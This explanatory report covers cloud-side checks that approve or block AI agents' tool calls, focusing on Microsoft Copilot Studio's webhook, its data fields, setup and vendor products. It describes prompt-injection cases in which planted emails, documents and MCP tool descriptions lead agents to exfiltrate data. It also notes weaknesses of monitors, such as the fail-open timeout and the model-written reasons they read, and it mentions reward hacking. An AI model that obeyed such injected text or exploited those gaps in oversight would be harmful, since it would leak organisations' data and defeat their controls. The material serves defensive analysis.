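# Cloud-side enforcement of agent security policy: webhooks, tool gateways and endpoint-defence products

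## What is a cloud-side security check on an AI agent, and why place it outside the agent?

An AI agent is a language model that can choose and run tools over several steps, using, for example, a mail account, a customer database or a command line. A cloud-side security check is a separate service that receives an action the agent proposes and returns a decision to allow or block it before it runs. Companies use these checks because an outsider can manipulate an agent into misusing its legitimate access, which ordinary access controls are bad at detecting. Microsoft Copilot Studio, a product companies use to build their own agents, has offered such a check since September 2025. Microsoft documents the interface publicly, which makes it the easiest case to study in detail.

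### From text to action

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the agent runtime, turns that text into actions. The runtime sends the model text containing the builder's instructions, the user's request and a description of each tool. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with given input values. For example, it might call the email tool with an address, a subject and a body. The runtime runs the tool with credentials it holds, adds the result to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

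A security check can run after the model makes a request and before the runtime executes it. At that point the request has a definite form that another program can inspect, and it has not yet changed anything outside the agent.

Copilot Studio calls the planning part of its runtime the orchestrator. According to Microsoft's Defender security researchers, a user's message or an automatic trigger, such as an incoming email, leads the orchestrator to assemble a plan of several steps. The plan can draw on topics (scripted conversation flows), tools, and knowledge sources (documents, websites and business systems that the agent can search). Because nobody writes the plan in advance, the researchers treat an agent's abilities as equivalent to code execution within a sandbox. Whoever steers the plan can run anything the agent can run, but is limited to the agent's own capabilities.

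### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the builder's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has read all reach the model as text, and the model can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. In its announcement of the Copilot Studio feature, Microsoft describes two types of attack: a user can type the hostile text into the chat (a "user prompt injection attack"), or someone can hide it in content that the agent reads later (a "cross prompt injection attack"). The second is the harder problem for a company, because the attacker may not need access to the agent, only a way to get it to read an email or document.

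In an example from the Defender researchers, a finance agent processes every message that arrives in an invoice mailbox. It copies payment details into a customer database, emails the sender a confirmation, and can consult a finance policy file that the company uploaded. An attacker sends a message that looks like an invoice but contains instructions to search the knowledge base for unrelated sensitive information and email it back. The agent's orchestrator may then add a knowledge search and an email to its plan. The company built the agent to do both, so a control that checks only permissions would allow them.

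An agent's permissions can even give an attacker access he doesn't have himself. In another of the researchers' scenarios, an employee plants instructions in a document he is allowed to edit on SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. When the agent processes that document, it opens a second file, transactions.pdf, which the agent can open but the employee cannot, and then tries to email the contents to an outside domain. Defender blocks the email, but the agent has already read the file.

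Both scenarios are illustrations inspired by observed and emerging techniques, and the researchers don't report how often Defender catches or misses such attempts. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* relays figures from Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report, based on 90 days of telemetry from AI workloads on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Of the attack activity Microsoft observed, 52% was malicious links injected through model and tool outputs, 16% was attempts to bypass the model's safety training and other safeguards, 12% was abuse of tools and agents, and 10% was abuse of identities and credentials. These figures suggest that hostile text does pass through tool outputs outside the laboratory, but as shares of detected activity, they don't show how many attacks worked or how many a typical agent faces.

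Copilot Studio already has default filters that block suspicious prompts from both routes of injection. Microsoft sells the outside check as an additional layer for organisations with "advanced security needs". The filters have to recognise hostile text, which an attacker can rephrase without limit. The outside check can examine the action the agent is about to take, such as mailing a confidential file to an unknown domain, regardless of how the prompt was phrased. This is an advantage in the SharePoint case, but a smaller one when the harmful action closely resembles the agent's normal work.

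### Deciding is one job, enforcing is another

Copilot Studio reaches the outside check through a webhook, an HTTPS address that a platform calls when a set event occurs. Copilot Studio calls it before a tool runs. The decision service at that address receives the proposed action with some context and returns "allow" or "block". The enforcement point is the part of the system that holds, releases or stops the action.

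In Copilot Studio, Defender returned a verdict and Microsoft's orchestrator blocked the email, though in everyday speech people would say that Defender blocked it. The decision service never calls the tool itself, holds none of its credentials and cannot stop a call that is already under way. Administrators can also connect another vendor's service or one their company wrote, an arrangement Microsoft calls "bring your own protection".

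The strength of the check therefore depends on both the orchestrator and the decision service, which may come from different companies. Even a perfect decision service cannot block an action that the orchestrator never submits. The orchestrator also determines what happens when no verdict arrives. In the preview that Microsoft announced, if the decision service did not respond within one second, the agent proceeded as if the action had been approved.

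Other products enforce policy at different points. A tool gateway is a server that sits between agents and their tools and can block calls. An endpoint-defence product is security software that runs on laptops and servers. It can enforce policy through a hook, a defined point at which an agent program hands control to outside code before continuing.

### Three tests from 1972

The problem of controlling a program that one cannot trust is much older than language models. James Anderson, in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, considered computers shared by people with different clearances, any of whom might run a hostile program. His answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach a file, a device or another program against what that program's user may do. He set three requirements:

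- The system must always invoke the mechanism, with no path around it.
- The mechanism must be tamperproof, so that the programs it governs cannot alter it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can be sure that it works as intended.

These tests are the standard for judging the checks that vendors now sell for agents. They also explain why a check inside the agent is a poor idea. If a builder writes "always ask a person before sending money" into the agent's instructions, the rule works only if the model follows it, and an injected document can cause the model to ignore it. The rule therefore fails both the first and second tests. According to Mondaq, Microsoft's Digital Defense Report similarly warns that human approval becomes "a systemic risk" when companies rely on it too heavily, because the system that an attacker targets is often the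 one that decides when to call in the human.

Moving the check outside the model helps with both of those tests, but much less with the third. Anderson's mechanism had to look up whether a given user could reach a given file, and a program that does this can be small. For the finance agent, that lookup returns yes, so to stop the attacker's search, the decision service has to judge whether the search fits the agent's purpose. The Defender researchers describe their product as evaluating the "intent and destination" of every action. Nobody knows how to write a small, fully testable program that judges intent. Engineers could plausibly verify the enforcement point, because holding a call, waiting for a verdict and obeying it is simple logic. For the judgement itself, customers have to rely on measured error rates instead of proof.

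### How Microsoft's checks arrived

The public preview in Copilot Studio reached all customers by 10 September 2025. Microsoft then told customers that general availability would follow on 10 December 2025, according to a copy of the notice on the website of itelio, an IT services company. That date is best read as a plan, because the notice opens with a mention of a revised release schedule and the documentation it links to was still labelled "preview".

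Microsoft (2026) next announced, on 30 April, Defender capabilities in the tooling gateway of Agent 365, its system for deploying, organising and governing agents. Four days later, *Your AI agents are now employees* (Cornelissen, 2026), a guest post on Microsoft's security community blog, described them as still in preview. Agent 365 itself became generally available on 1 May. Microsoft (2026) said the same day that Defender and Intune, its device-management product, would find and manage agents running on Windows machines, starting with OpenClaw and followed by GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code.

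CRN's *Microsoft’s Vasu Jakkal On Why AI Agents Need Human-Level Security Controls* (2026) reports that in June, in connection with its Build conference, Microsoft expanded Agent 365 to cover local agents as well as cloud ones. In product announcements, it is easy to confuse finding an agent on a laptop, or blocking the program from starting, with the finer control of holding each tool call until a check allows or denies it.

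### The October 2026 argument

Microsoft made its most general case for outside controls a year after the first preview, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, published an essay on X called "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era" on 10 October 2026. He argued that an engineer can trace ordinary software's behaviour to a specific code path, but nobody can trace a current model's output to particular training data or weights. Yet companies, he wrote, give these models sensitive data and let them take critical actions.

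In passages reproduced in Financial Express' *Insider risks*, Nadella also said that a supplier's assurances do not relieve the company of responsibility. He argued that the company should treat the model as an insider risk because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. Businesses have long handled this risk by establishing identity, limiting privileges, logging activity and containing the damage. NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026) quotes his central line: "We need to separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

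Clubic's *Pour le patron de Microsoft, l'IA ne doit pas rester une boite* reports that Nadella set aside the question of whether models share their makers' intentions and appealed to a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or alter the mechanisms that govern its permissions. Those are Anderson's first two tests. Clubic's account doesn't mention the third, smallness, which is the hardest to reconcile with Microsoft's next announcement.

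Microsoft's security blog lists that announcement, made on 19 October, as "Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed." Nadim Abdo, the company's vice-president for identity and network access, repeated Nadella's principle when he wrote that controls over what a model can access and do "must sit outside the model" (quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools*). The webhook design closely fits that description. Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, gave a reason that applies even without an attacker. She argued, in a post quoted by Business Today's *AI models cannot be trusted*, that developers train models to attain results, which often leads to reward hacking (satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended job), and that models are not optimised for an organisation's norms. If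 she is right, a decision service that only looks for signs of injection will miss part of the problem.

The main new feature of 19 October was Guardian Agents, which are AI agents that watch other agents. They are part of Project Perception, a multi-model security system that Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026) presented in July. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray*, Guardian Agents investigate why an agent's risk has changed, then recommend or apply containment. A companion feature, Dynamic Agent Risk, continually assesses that risk using signals from identity systems, devices, networks and the agent's own activity. Dynamic Conditional Access then changes the agent's permissions in response. If an expense-processing agent meets suspicious instructions and attempts something unrelated, the system could stop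 it from approving expenses but still let it review them. At higher risk, the system could isolate the runtime or stop the agent. These features change what the agent may attempt next, whereas a webhook verdict applies to one proposed action.

Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) explains that models are used to guard other models because a company running thousands or hundreds of thousands of agents cannot have people examine every alert. Nadella had warned about this arrangement in an essay nine days earlier. Business Today's *Satya Nadella flags ‘black box’ AI risks* describes his worry about "nested black boxes", in which an opaque model works inside an opaque orchestration system and is monitored by another opaque model. Microsoft replies that people set the policies and keep the consequential decisions, and that deterministic controls surround the models. This is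 a fair answer about enforcement, because a fixed rule can limit what a Guardian Agent can change, but it does not make the Guardian Agent's judgement easier to inspect.

Under30CEO's *AI Agent Security* (2026) reports a TechCrunch writer's view that Microsoft's approach is self-serving. Microsoft invests in OpenAI and Anthropic, sells cloud services to OpenAI, builds its own models, and wants customers to buy security tools from it rather than from the AI laboratories. These interests are a good reason to discount Microsoft's claims about how well its products work, which so far rest on its own scenarios. They are a weaker reason to reject the principle, because Anderson reached it half a century earlier with no commercial stake in agents, and it would favour a rival's decision service just as much.

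The objection applies more strongly to the word "independent". A company that runs its agents in Copilot Studio and checks them with Defender has separated the model from the control over it, but it has bought both the orchestrator and the control from Microsoft. It can replace Defender with a third party's service or its own, but it can't replace the enforcement point, because Microsoft's orchestrator still carries out the verdict.

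## How does a cloud platform ask an outside service before it runs a tool?

Before running a tool, Copilot Studio sends the decision service a web request describing the proposed call and waits up to one second for an answer. Microsoft publishes the request and reply formats, and several security vendors have used them to connect their products.

### An email with one address too many

In Microsoft's documented example, a user asks an agent to email a customer. The agent asks which customer, and the user answers John Doe. The orchestrator runs a tool called "Get customer email by name", which returns customer@foobar.com. It then picks the "Send email" tool and enters the customer's address as the recipient and hacker@evil.com as a blind copy (BCC), which the customer would never see.

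Microsoft doesn't explain where the second address came from, and it appears in neither the conversation nor the lookup result. A hidden instruction is the obvious explanation, but the service couldn't distinguish that from a mistake by the model.

Before the email can go out, the following happens:

1. The orchestrator holds the call and obtains an access token from Microsoft Entra, the company's identity system.
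2. It sends a POST request (a web request that carries data) to the service's `/analyze-tool-execution` address. The token goes in the header and the proposed call in the body.
3. The service checks the token, evaluates the call and replies.
4. The orchestrator reads the reply and either runs the tool or doesn't.

The request carries a good deal of context, but only a few fields matter for this email:

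| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `userMessage` | Send an email to the customer | What the user asked for |
| `thought` | User wants to notify customer | The orchestrator's stated reason for choosing the tool |
| `previousToolOutputs` | customer@foobar.com | What the lookup returned |
| `toolDefinition` | Send email | The tool that the orchestrator wants to run |
| `inputValues` | to: customer@foobar.com; bcc: hacker@evil.com | What the tool will receive |

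A useful rule would compare each recipient with the addresses that the lookup returned, so it would accept the customer's address and reject the hacker's. A rule against sending email outside the company would be less useful. It would catch the blind copy, but it would also stop the legitimate message, because the customer has an outside address too. Microsoft leaves the choice of rule to whoever runs the service.

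Copying the example exactly could cause two problems. The lookup tool and the email tool have the same identifier, `tool-123`, so a rule based on that identifier would treat finding an address and sending a message as the same action. The field for earlier results is spelled `previousToolOutputs` in the example but `previousToolsOutputs` in the reference table below it. Because the field is optional, a program that looked for the wrong spelling might conclude that no tool had run before, without raising an error.

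The orchestrator makes a separate request for each step. Microsoft's launch post instead describes Copilot Studio as sending the plan to the outside system before the agent begins to execute it, but the request format has room for only one tool, alongside identifiers for the plan and the step. Microsoft's Defender researchers also describe a call before each tool, topic or knowledge action. A single check at the start would miss too much, because details such as the customer's address in the email example aren't known until the lookup has run.

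### What the service can answer

Microsoft's sample reply to the email request has four fields:

- `blockAction` is true. This is the only required field, and a service that wants to allow the call sends false.
- `reasonCode` is 112. Each provider defines its own codes, so the same number can mean something else at another vendor.
- `reason` is an explanation for people, which here refers to a "noncompliant email address in the BCC field".
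- `diagnostics` holds details for debugging, in this case the name of the suspicious field and the address in it.

The outside service cannot correct a tool call, because its reply has no field for a changed input. If an email to a customer, John Doe, includes a blind copy to a hacker, the sensible fix would be to delete the blind copy and send the email to John Doe. The service can only block the whole email, so John Doe doesn't receive it either.

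The service also cannot hold the call while it asks a person whether the second address is all right. *Control 1.8*, a community guide to protecting Copilot Studio agents in financial firms, lists "warn" as a third response, but Microsoft's format has no such value. A company could program its service to block the email and then message a manager. If the manager approved, someone would have to make the agent try again, and the service would have to remember the approval.

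The service returns both verdicts with HTTP status 200, the standard code for a successful web request. If it cannot process a request, for example because the tool definition is missing, it returns an error status with an error code and a message. Without a verdict, the orchestrator follows the administrator's error setting, which by default lets the agent continue.

Microsoft tells developers to accept unfamiliar fields and not to refuse a request because of its version number. A service that doesn't follow this advice could return repeated errors after a harmless change on Microsoft's side, and under the default setting each error would let a tool run.

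### How the service knows who is calling

A decision service must verify that a request comes from a particular company's Copilot Studio. Otherwise, anyone who found the service's address could send it made-up tool calls and learn which ones it blocks. Many web services solve this with a shared secret, such as a key that both sides store. Somebody has to create the key, transfer it safely and replace it from time to time, and anyone who steals it can impersonate the caller.

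Copilot Studio uses a federated credential instead. The company first registers an application in Entra, which gives Copilot Studio an identity to use when it calls the service. An administrator then records on that registration whose signature Entra should accept and which name the caller must present. Microsoft's setup instructions call these the issuer and the subject. The issuer is Entra's login service for the company's tenant, which is the company's separate account in Microsoft's cloud. The subject combines the tenant's ID, a fixed identifier and the address of the decision service.

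When Copilot Studio needs a token, it presents a signed statement containing the issuer and the subject. Entra compares them with the recorded values and, if they match, issues an access token for the registered application. The company has no secret to store because the signature serves as proof. The signing key never leaves Microsoft, so an attacker who read the issuer and subject could not produce the signature.

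The subject includes the service's address, so the credential works only for that address, and a company that changes provider needs a new one. The address must also match exactly. One of Microsoft's sample error messages contains an encoded address that, when decoded, ends in a zero-width space. This character is invisible and easy to pick up when copying an address from a web page. If only one copy of the address contains it, Entra finds no matching credential.

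A valid token proves who is calling, but the service's operator still has to decide which callers to accept. Microsoft suggests using a list of approved application IDs or a system of roles. Defender rejects applications not on its list. Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, asks customers to enter their application and tenant IDs in its settings, then verifies and approves the application.

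The token authenticates only the request. Microsoft's format includes no signature for the reply, so Copilot Studio relies on the HTTPS connection to verify that the verdict came from the right server.

### Who sets it up

The settings for a Defender connection are spread across Entra, Defender and the admin centre of Power Platform, the Microsoft product family that includes Copilot Studio. In a large company, three different people may be responsible for these.

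The Defender administrator first copies the service's address from the Defender portal, because the Entra credential has to include it. The Entra administrator then creates the application and its credential, either by hand or with a Microsoft PowerShell script that has a trial mode. The application's ID has to go into both Power Platform and Defender. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, the Defender administrator gets the ID from the Power Platform administrator and enters it in the Defender portal.

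The Power Platform administrator opens the "Additional threat detection" form, selects an environment and agrees to share data with the provider. The administrator then enters the application ID and the service's address, chooses what should happen on an error, and saves. The save fails if the Entra application is misconfigured, the provider hasn't authorised it or the service can't be reached.

Microsoft requires every decision service to offer a second address, `/validate`, for this kind of setup test. Copilot Studio sends it a token and an empty body, and the service reports whether it is ready. A successful result shows that the connection works, but the test contains no tool call, so it gives little evidence of how the service will judge one.

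The process is much the same with another vendor, except that the administrator uses that vendor's portal instead of Defender's. Zenity has separate addresses for Europe and the United States, so the administrator also chooses a region when filling in the form. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS Integrates with Microsoft Copilot Studio for AI Security* (2025) announced a connection through the same interface for the company's AI security product.

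An environment in Power Platform is a separate space for a set of agents, apps and data. A company might have one for development and another for production. Administrators can apply the check to one environment, several or a defined group, and different environments can use different services. If nobody has configured the check for an environment, its agents get no outside check through this route. Each request includes the environment's ID, so a company can also use one service for all environments and have it apply stricter rules in production.

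The form accepts only one service address. If a company wanted both Defender and a rival product to check the same call, it would have to build a service that queried both and combined their answers within the one-second limit.

An administrator can also turn on the wrong setting. Jeffrey Appel's blog, which walks through a full installation, shows a separate Power Platform switch that lets Defender compile an inventory of the company's agents. After turning it on, Appel still had to complete the "Additional threat detection" form to connect the real-time check. *Control 1.8* instead describes real-time protection as part of the inventory switch and the form as a route for third-party and custom services. Microsoft's instructions support Appel's account, because they send Defender customers through the same external threat detection setup as everyone else. An administrator who followed *Control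 1.8* could end up with a list of agents and no check on what they do.

### What happens after a block

If the service blocks the email to John Doe, the tool doesn't run and neither address receives anything. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what the agent does next. The developer documentation says the agent will "skip the tool", while the administrator documentation says the agent "immediately stops processing" and tells the user that their message is blocked.

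An agent that only skipped the tool could continue with the rest of its plan. It might try the email again without the blind copy, which would be helpful, or it might find another way to get the message to the hacker, since whatever caused the first attempt could still be in its context. If the agent stops instead, the user has to make a new request.

Most of the evidence suggests that the agent stops when a tool call is blocked, rather than skipping the tool and continuing. The launch post says that the agent stops and informs the user. *Protect Copilot Studio AI Agents in Real Time with Microsoft Defender* (Cohen, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Defender blog, says that the agent "halts processing". The word "skip" occurs in a one-sentence summary for developers, and may mean only that the tool doesn't run. Microsoft's newer overview of Defender's protections for AI describes blocking an action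 before it executes, but doesn't say what the agent does afterwards.

The conversation may continue even if the agent stops. In a scenario from Microsoft's Defender researchers, an attacker questions a public support chatbot to find out what tools and information it has. Defender detects the probing and blocks any later tool calls that result from it. This suggests that the attacker can keep sending messages and that Defender has to block each resulting call. The chatbot requires no login, so the attacker could presumably start a new conversation if this one ended.

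A block doesn't undo earlier steps either. Suppose the finance agent from the invoice example has already added payment details to the customer database when Defender blocks its search for sensitive information. The new record stays, and the sender may never get the usual confirmation. An incoming email starts this agent, so there is no user in a chat, and Microsoft doesn't explain who would receive the notice that a message was blocked.

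When a user sees a notice, it may not show which protection stopped the agent. Microsoft's list of Copilot Studio error codes has entries for the built-in content filters but none specifically for a block by an outside service. Appel asked his test agent to send data to hacker@hacker.com, and it refused with the code `openAIJailBreak`. That refusal came from the built-in filter, which works even when the outside check is off. An administrator therefore can't confirm that the webhook works by trying an obvious attack and seeing a refusal. A better test would use an ordinary request that the filters allow but the decision service is set to block.

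The logs are more informative. The agent's Activity History in Copilot Studio shows the blocked call, with an error message that attributes the block to threat detection. Copilot Studio also creates an audit record of every exchange with the outside service, including approvals, so a company can review what the service allowed. According to Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analyst firm, the Defender integration logs all of an agent's outbound tool calls in Purview, Microsoft's compliance product. Each request to the service also carries a tracing ID, which should help a company match its records with an outside provider's.

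When Defender is the decision service and blocks an action, it also raises an alert, which Microsoft classes as informational. Cohen argues that most single alerts need no immediate response because Defender has already stopped the action. Repeated attempts are more worrying, so Defender combines the alerts with signals from email, devices and user accounts to show whether somebody is persistently targeting the company.

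Investigators can use the conversation transcripts to see how the orchestrator planned its actions. Pluto Security, which tested Copilot Studio agents in its own research tenant, found that the transcripts include each step of the plan and the orchestrator's stated reason for it. Across ten transcripts, they became available an average of 30.1 minutes after the session ended, with little variation.

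Security staff can miss blocks even when the check is working. Defender's alerts depend on a separate Microsoft 365 connector, and if it is disconnected, Defender still blocks actions but the alerts don't appear in its portal. *Control 1.8* reports that blocked prompts also don't always appear in advanced hunting, Defender's tool for searching security events, and that Microsoft has acknowledged the problem. A security team with an empty alert queue should therefore check the connector and the Copilot Studio logs before concluding that nobody has attacked its agents.

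## What can the outside service see?

The decision service receives the proposed tool call, the user's message, some identifiers and usually the recent conversation and earlier tool results. It doesn't receive the agent's instructions, the result of the proposed call or the agent's final answer. The published request format is narrower than the "all relevant context" that Microsoft's Defender researchers describe, and one major vendor analyses only a small part of what it receives.

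### The four parts of the request

Every request has four parts, but Microsoft makes much of the context inside them optional:

| Part | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Planner context | The user's message | The orchestrator's reason for choosing the tool, recent chat messages, recent tool outputs |
| Tool definition | The tool's ID, type, name and description | Descriptions of its inputs and outputs |
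| Input values | The values the tool will receive | |
| Conversation metadata | The conversation ID, and the agent's ID, tenant, environment and published status | The user, the trigger, the agent's version, plan and step IDs, the parent agent component |

A valid request could therefore contain one message, one tool and its inputs, with no history. Microsoft doesn't explain when Copilot Studio leaves out the optional fields. Microsoft's administrator guide and CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the setup guide for a competing security product, both list the chat history, earlier outputs and reasoning among the data Copilot Studio shares. A service will probably receive these fields most of the time, but it needs a rule for when they are missing.

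The planner context lets a service compare the call with what the user asked for, but Microsoft and CrowdStrike differ on what its required field contains. In Microsoft's email example, the field holds the user's first message, "Send an email to the customer", although the user has since named the customer as John Doe. CrowdStrike describes the field as the user's most recent prompt. If Microsoft's example is right, a service would also need the optional chat history to identify the customer.

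It is also unclear what the user-message field contains when there is no user. For the finance agent, the Defender researchers say that the request about its knowledge search includes context from the email that started it. The trigger field holds only an ID and a schema name, so the email's text must go somewhere else, perhaps into the user-message field. If so, a service that treats that field as a legitimate user's wishes would also treat instructions in an attacker's email as legitimate.

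Earlier tool outputs matter because hidden instructions often enter through them. A service can scan them for hostile text, or check whether an address in the new call came from a lookup. But Microsoft promises only "recent" outputs without giving a number, and CrowdStrike describes the outputs as results from the current plan. A document that the agent read several questions ago could still influence the model without appearing in the request.

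Each earlier output comes with the name of the tool that produced it, but not the tool's inputs. The service can see that a lookup returned customer@foobar.com, but not whose address the agent looked up. It could work this out by storing every request and matching them by conversation ID, because Copilot Studio should have sent it a request for the lookup too.

A service can infer from the tool definition what kind of action is coming, such as reading a file or sending a message. But the tool's name and description are only text, and someone outside the company may have written them. Agents often reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers. Pluto Security found that Copilot Studio fetches MCP tool descriptions from the server at the start of each chat session. The server's operator can change a description after the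 agent's builder has reviewed it, and Copilot Studio doesn't notify the builder. The request has no field for the server's address or the previous description, so a service can detect a change only if it keeps its own copies of the descriptions.

The definition also covers only the tool that is about to run, but the model may have read descriptions of many others. In one of Pluto's tests, the orchestrator copied a web address from an MCP tool description into its answer. A hostile description of one tool could presumably also lead an agent to misuse a different tool. The request would then describe the second tool accurately but omit the hostile description.

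The input values are the strongest evidence in the request because they are what the tool will receive, regardless of why the model chose them. But they can be incomplete. For example, Microsoft's sample email tool takes two addresses but no subject or body, so a service would have no message text to inspect. Microsoft presumably simplified the example, but real tools can have the same problem. If a tool takes a file's ID and uses it to attach the file, the service receives the ID but not the file's contents.

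The metadata helps a service put a call in context. The service could be stricter with published agents than with drafts, count a user's blocked attempts, or use the conversation and plan IDs to connect a series of calls. A parent component ID can indicate that the call came from a subagent, a smaller agent working for the main one. This is useful because Pluto found that a second builder can add a subagent to a shared agent, with instructions that the first builder can't read with the default role. The service can't see those instructions in the request either.

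### The orchestrator's stated reason

The `thought` field is the only field that gives a reason for the call, but it is unreliable because the model that chose the tool also wrote the explanation, after reading the same text. If a hidden instruction has misled the model into treating a file copy as a customer's request, the model may give that request as its reason without any intent to deceive. An attacker could also supply a plausible reason along with the instruction.

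In Microsoft's example, the email has a hacker's address in the blind copy field. The reason given is "User wants to notify customer", which is true with or without that address. A service that compared the reason only with the user's message would find nothing wrong.

Pluto's tests show how outside text can get into these explanations. One transcript has a field with the same name, in which the orchestrator justified choosing a tool for questions about company policy by repeating the tool's own description. For an MCP tool, the server's operator writes that description, so a hostile operator could write part of the explanation that a security service later reads.

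The field can still be useful when the orchestrator reports an attack in it. In some of Pluto's injection tests, the orchestrator wrote that it had found "a clear prompt injection attack" and listed what the attacker wanted. A service could reasonably treat such a statement as a warning about the rest of the conversation, but the absence of one doesn't show that the conversation is safe. Pluto found that Copilot Studio sometimes gave suspicious content less weight without recording a reason. When the researchers worded an injection as ordinary product information, the agent passed on the injected link without any warning.

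### What the request leaves out

The published format has no field for the agent's own instructions, which is a serious gap for a service that is supposed to judge whether an action fits the agent's purpose. The finance agent's builder told it to handle only invoice data and basic finance questions. Given those instructions, a search for unrelated sensitive information is suspicious, but a service that relied on the request alone would have to guess the agent's job from the conversation and the tools.

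A provider may be able to get the instructions another way. Microsoft documents a table called AgentsInfo that includes each agent's instructions, permissions, declared tools and the ID its original platform gave it. Security staff can search this table in Defender, and Microsoft's inventory covers Copilot Studio agents managed through Agent 365. A service with access to the table could look up the agent that made the call. However, the table stores snapshots, so an entry might be older than the agent's latest change. Microsoft also doesn't say whether Defender checks the table before giving a verdict.

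The request also omits the user's permissions. It can identify the user and their tenant, but it doesn't show which files that person may open or whether the tool will run with the user's account or someone else's. In the SharePoint example, the employee who planted the instructions couldn't open transactions.pdf, but the agent could. To discover this mismatch, a service would have to query SharePoint or another system within the one-second limit. It would also have to check the permissions of the employee who edited the document, but the request identifies whoever is using the agent, who may be an innocent colleague.

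The service can't examine the result of the call either, because the tool hasn't run. The tool definition may describe the result's form, such as text. The inputs may be enough to judge an action that sends something, since they can contain what is leaving the company. When an action reads something, the danger may be in the result. For example, a document may contain confidential data or a hidden instruction, but the service has to decide whether to let the agent open it before anyone has checked its contents.

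The service may see the result among the earlier outputs when the agent proposes its next tool call. The model has read the result by then, but the service can still block that call, as Defender did in the SharePoint example.

The outside service also can't see a tool's internal steps once the tool starts. The webhook request describes one call, even if that call starts a long process elsewhere. Copilot Studio's Computer Use tool is an extreme case, in which a model operates a web browser by looking at screenshots and choosing what to do next. Pluto gave it a task that lasted about two minutes and produced eight screenshots. The webhook format has no place for individual clicks, so a service would probably have to approve the whole task at the start. Software on the machine where a tool runs may be able to observe more, but the webhook doesn't pass that information on.

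Copilot Studio doesn't send the service the agent's answer before showing it to the user. The service may receive the answer later, in the chat history sent with the next tool call. If the agent makes no more tool calls, the service never receives it.

This allows an attack that needs no harmful tool call. Pluto found that Copilot Studio turns plain web addresses from outside content into clickable links in the agent's answers, including on a demonstration site that anyone can use without logging in. The chat doesn't show where a link came from, so a user may trust it as the agent's own advice. An outside service can check earlier tool outputs for such a link if the agent makes another call, but it can't remove the link from the answer.

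Defender customers may have a source of information besides the webhook. Microsoft says that Defender inspects user prompts, tool calls and tool responses for agents managed through Agent 365. Petri's *Microsoft Defender Adds Runtime Protection for AI Agents in Agent 365* reports that this includes the prompts and responses of Copilot Studio agents. If a company uses only the webhook, its provider may not see the same data.

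### What vendors do with the data

A vendor can receive a field without using it. CrowdStrike's AIDR, a security product for AI systems, connects through Microsoft's webhook. It receives the user's message, chat history, reasoning and earlier outputs, but analyses only the tool's name and input values.

CrowdStrike explains that the user's prompt has already reached the model by the time Copilot Studio calls AIDR. That is a good reason not to try to block the prompt at that point, but the prompt would still be worth checking because it would help establish whether the user asked for the action.

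For the email to John Doe, AIDR could apply a rule against the hacker's address or domain, but it couldn't compare that address with the result of the customer lookup. For the finance agent, it could search the knowledge query for forbidden terms, but it wouldn't analyse the email that led to the query, so it probably wouldn't block a query with normal wording.

A check that doesn't read the conversation, such as CrowdStrike's AIDR, is harder to mislead with a false story in the conversation, and its decisions should be easier to reproduce. However, AIDR also has to treat two identical emails the same way, even if a user requested one and an attacker caused the other.

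Other vendors claim to use more of the request. Zenity says it receives the prompt, chat history, earlier outputs, metadata, reasoning and inputs, and "analyzes this context" before allowing or blocking a call. It also claims to stop indirect prompt injection, which would be difficult without reading the earlier outputs. But its setup guide doesn't explain how much weight each field gets or give test results.

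Palo Alto Networks puts more emphasis on prompts. According to its *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System*, the service receives details of user prompts and analyses them for malicious intent. The company also provides a test phrase that should always trigger a block when a user types it into an agent. This suggests that the product reads the user's message, although it might instead find the phrase in a tool's inputs if the orchestrator copies it there.

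The instructions tell customers to try the phrase in any Copilot Studio agent. However, an agent that answered without planning to use a tool might never contact Palo Alto Networks, and the customer could wrongly conclude that the connection was broken. In its announcement for Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto Networks describes a broader check that includes the planned tool call and can block an email to the wrong recipient.

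Defender also seems to check more than the tool call's inputs. Microsoft says Defender blocks a tool call if it determines that "a prompt is suspicious", but doesn't publish a list of the fields Defender uses. A buyer can test whether any vendor's service uses context by sending the same tool call twice, once after a user asks for it and once after a planted document does. If the service never distinguishes the two cases, it probably makes little use of the context.

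### Where the data goes

The decision service may need to receive confidential information to judge whether an agent is leaking it. Suppose the SharePoint agent has read transactions.pdf and is about to email its contents. The request to the service can contain the text twice, once as an earlier tool output and once in the body of the email. Blocking the email keeps the text from the attacker, but the security provider has still received it.

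The same happens with legitimate work, and the chat history may also contain secrets. Pluto had the Computer Use tool type a password into a web form. The browser hid the characters in the screenshot, but the password appeared in plain text in a chat message stored in the transcript. If Copilot Studio included that message in the history for a later call, the provider would receive the password.

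Customers can't choose which fields to share. Microsoft says in its launch post that the data sharing "is not customizable" and advises organisations to enable the feature only if they are comfortable with it. A CrowdStrike customer therefore has to send the chat history and earlier outputs even though AIDR doesn't analyse them. AIDR logs the latest user message, conversation history and tool inputs. Customers can choose to log only metadata, which reduces what CrowdStrike keeps but not what Copilot Studio sends.

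Microsoft warns that a provider may process and store data outside the customer's region, and leaves it to the customer to check that the provider's terms meet its legal obligations. CrowdStrike offers its Copilot Studio connection in two US clouds and one European cloud, and Zenity lists one address in each of those regions. Neither lists an Australian location, which would be a problem for a company that had to keep its data in Australia. Even a European company can't tell from a European address where the provider keeps its logs, who can read them or how long it stores them.

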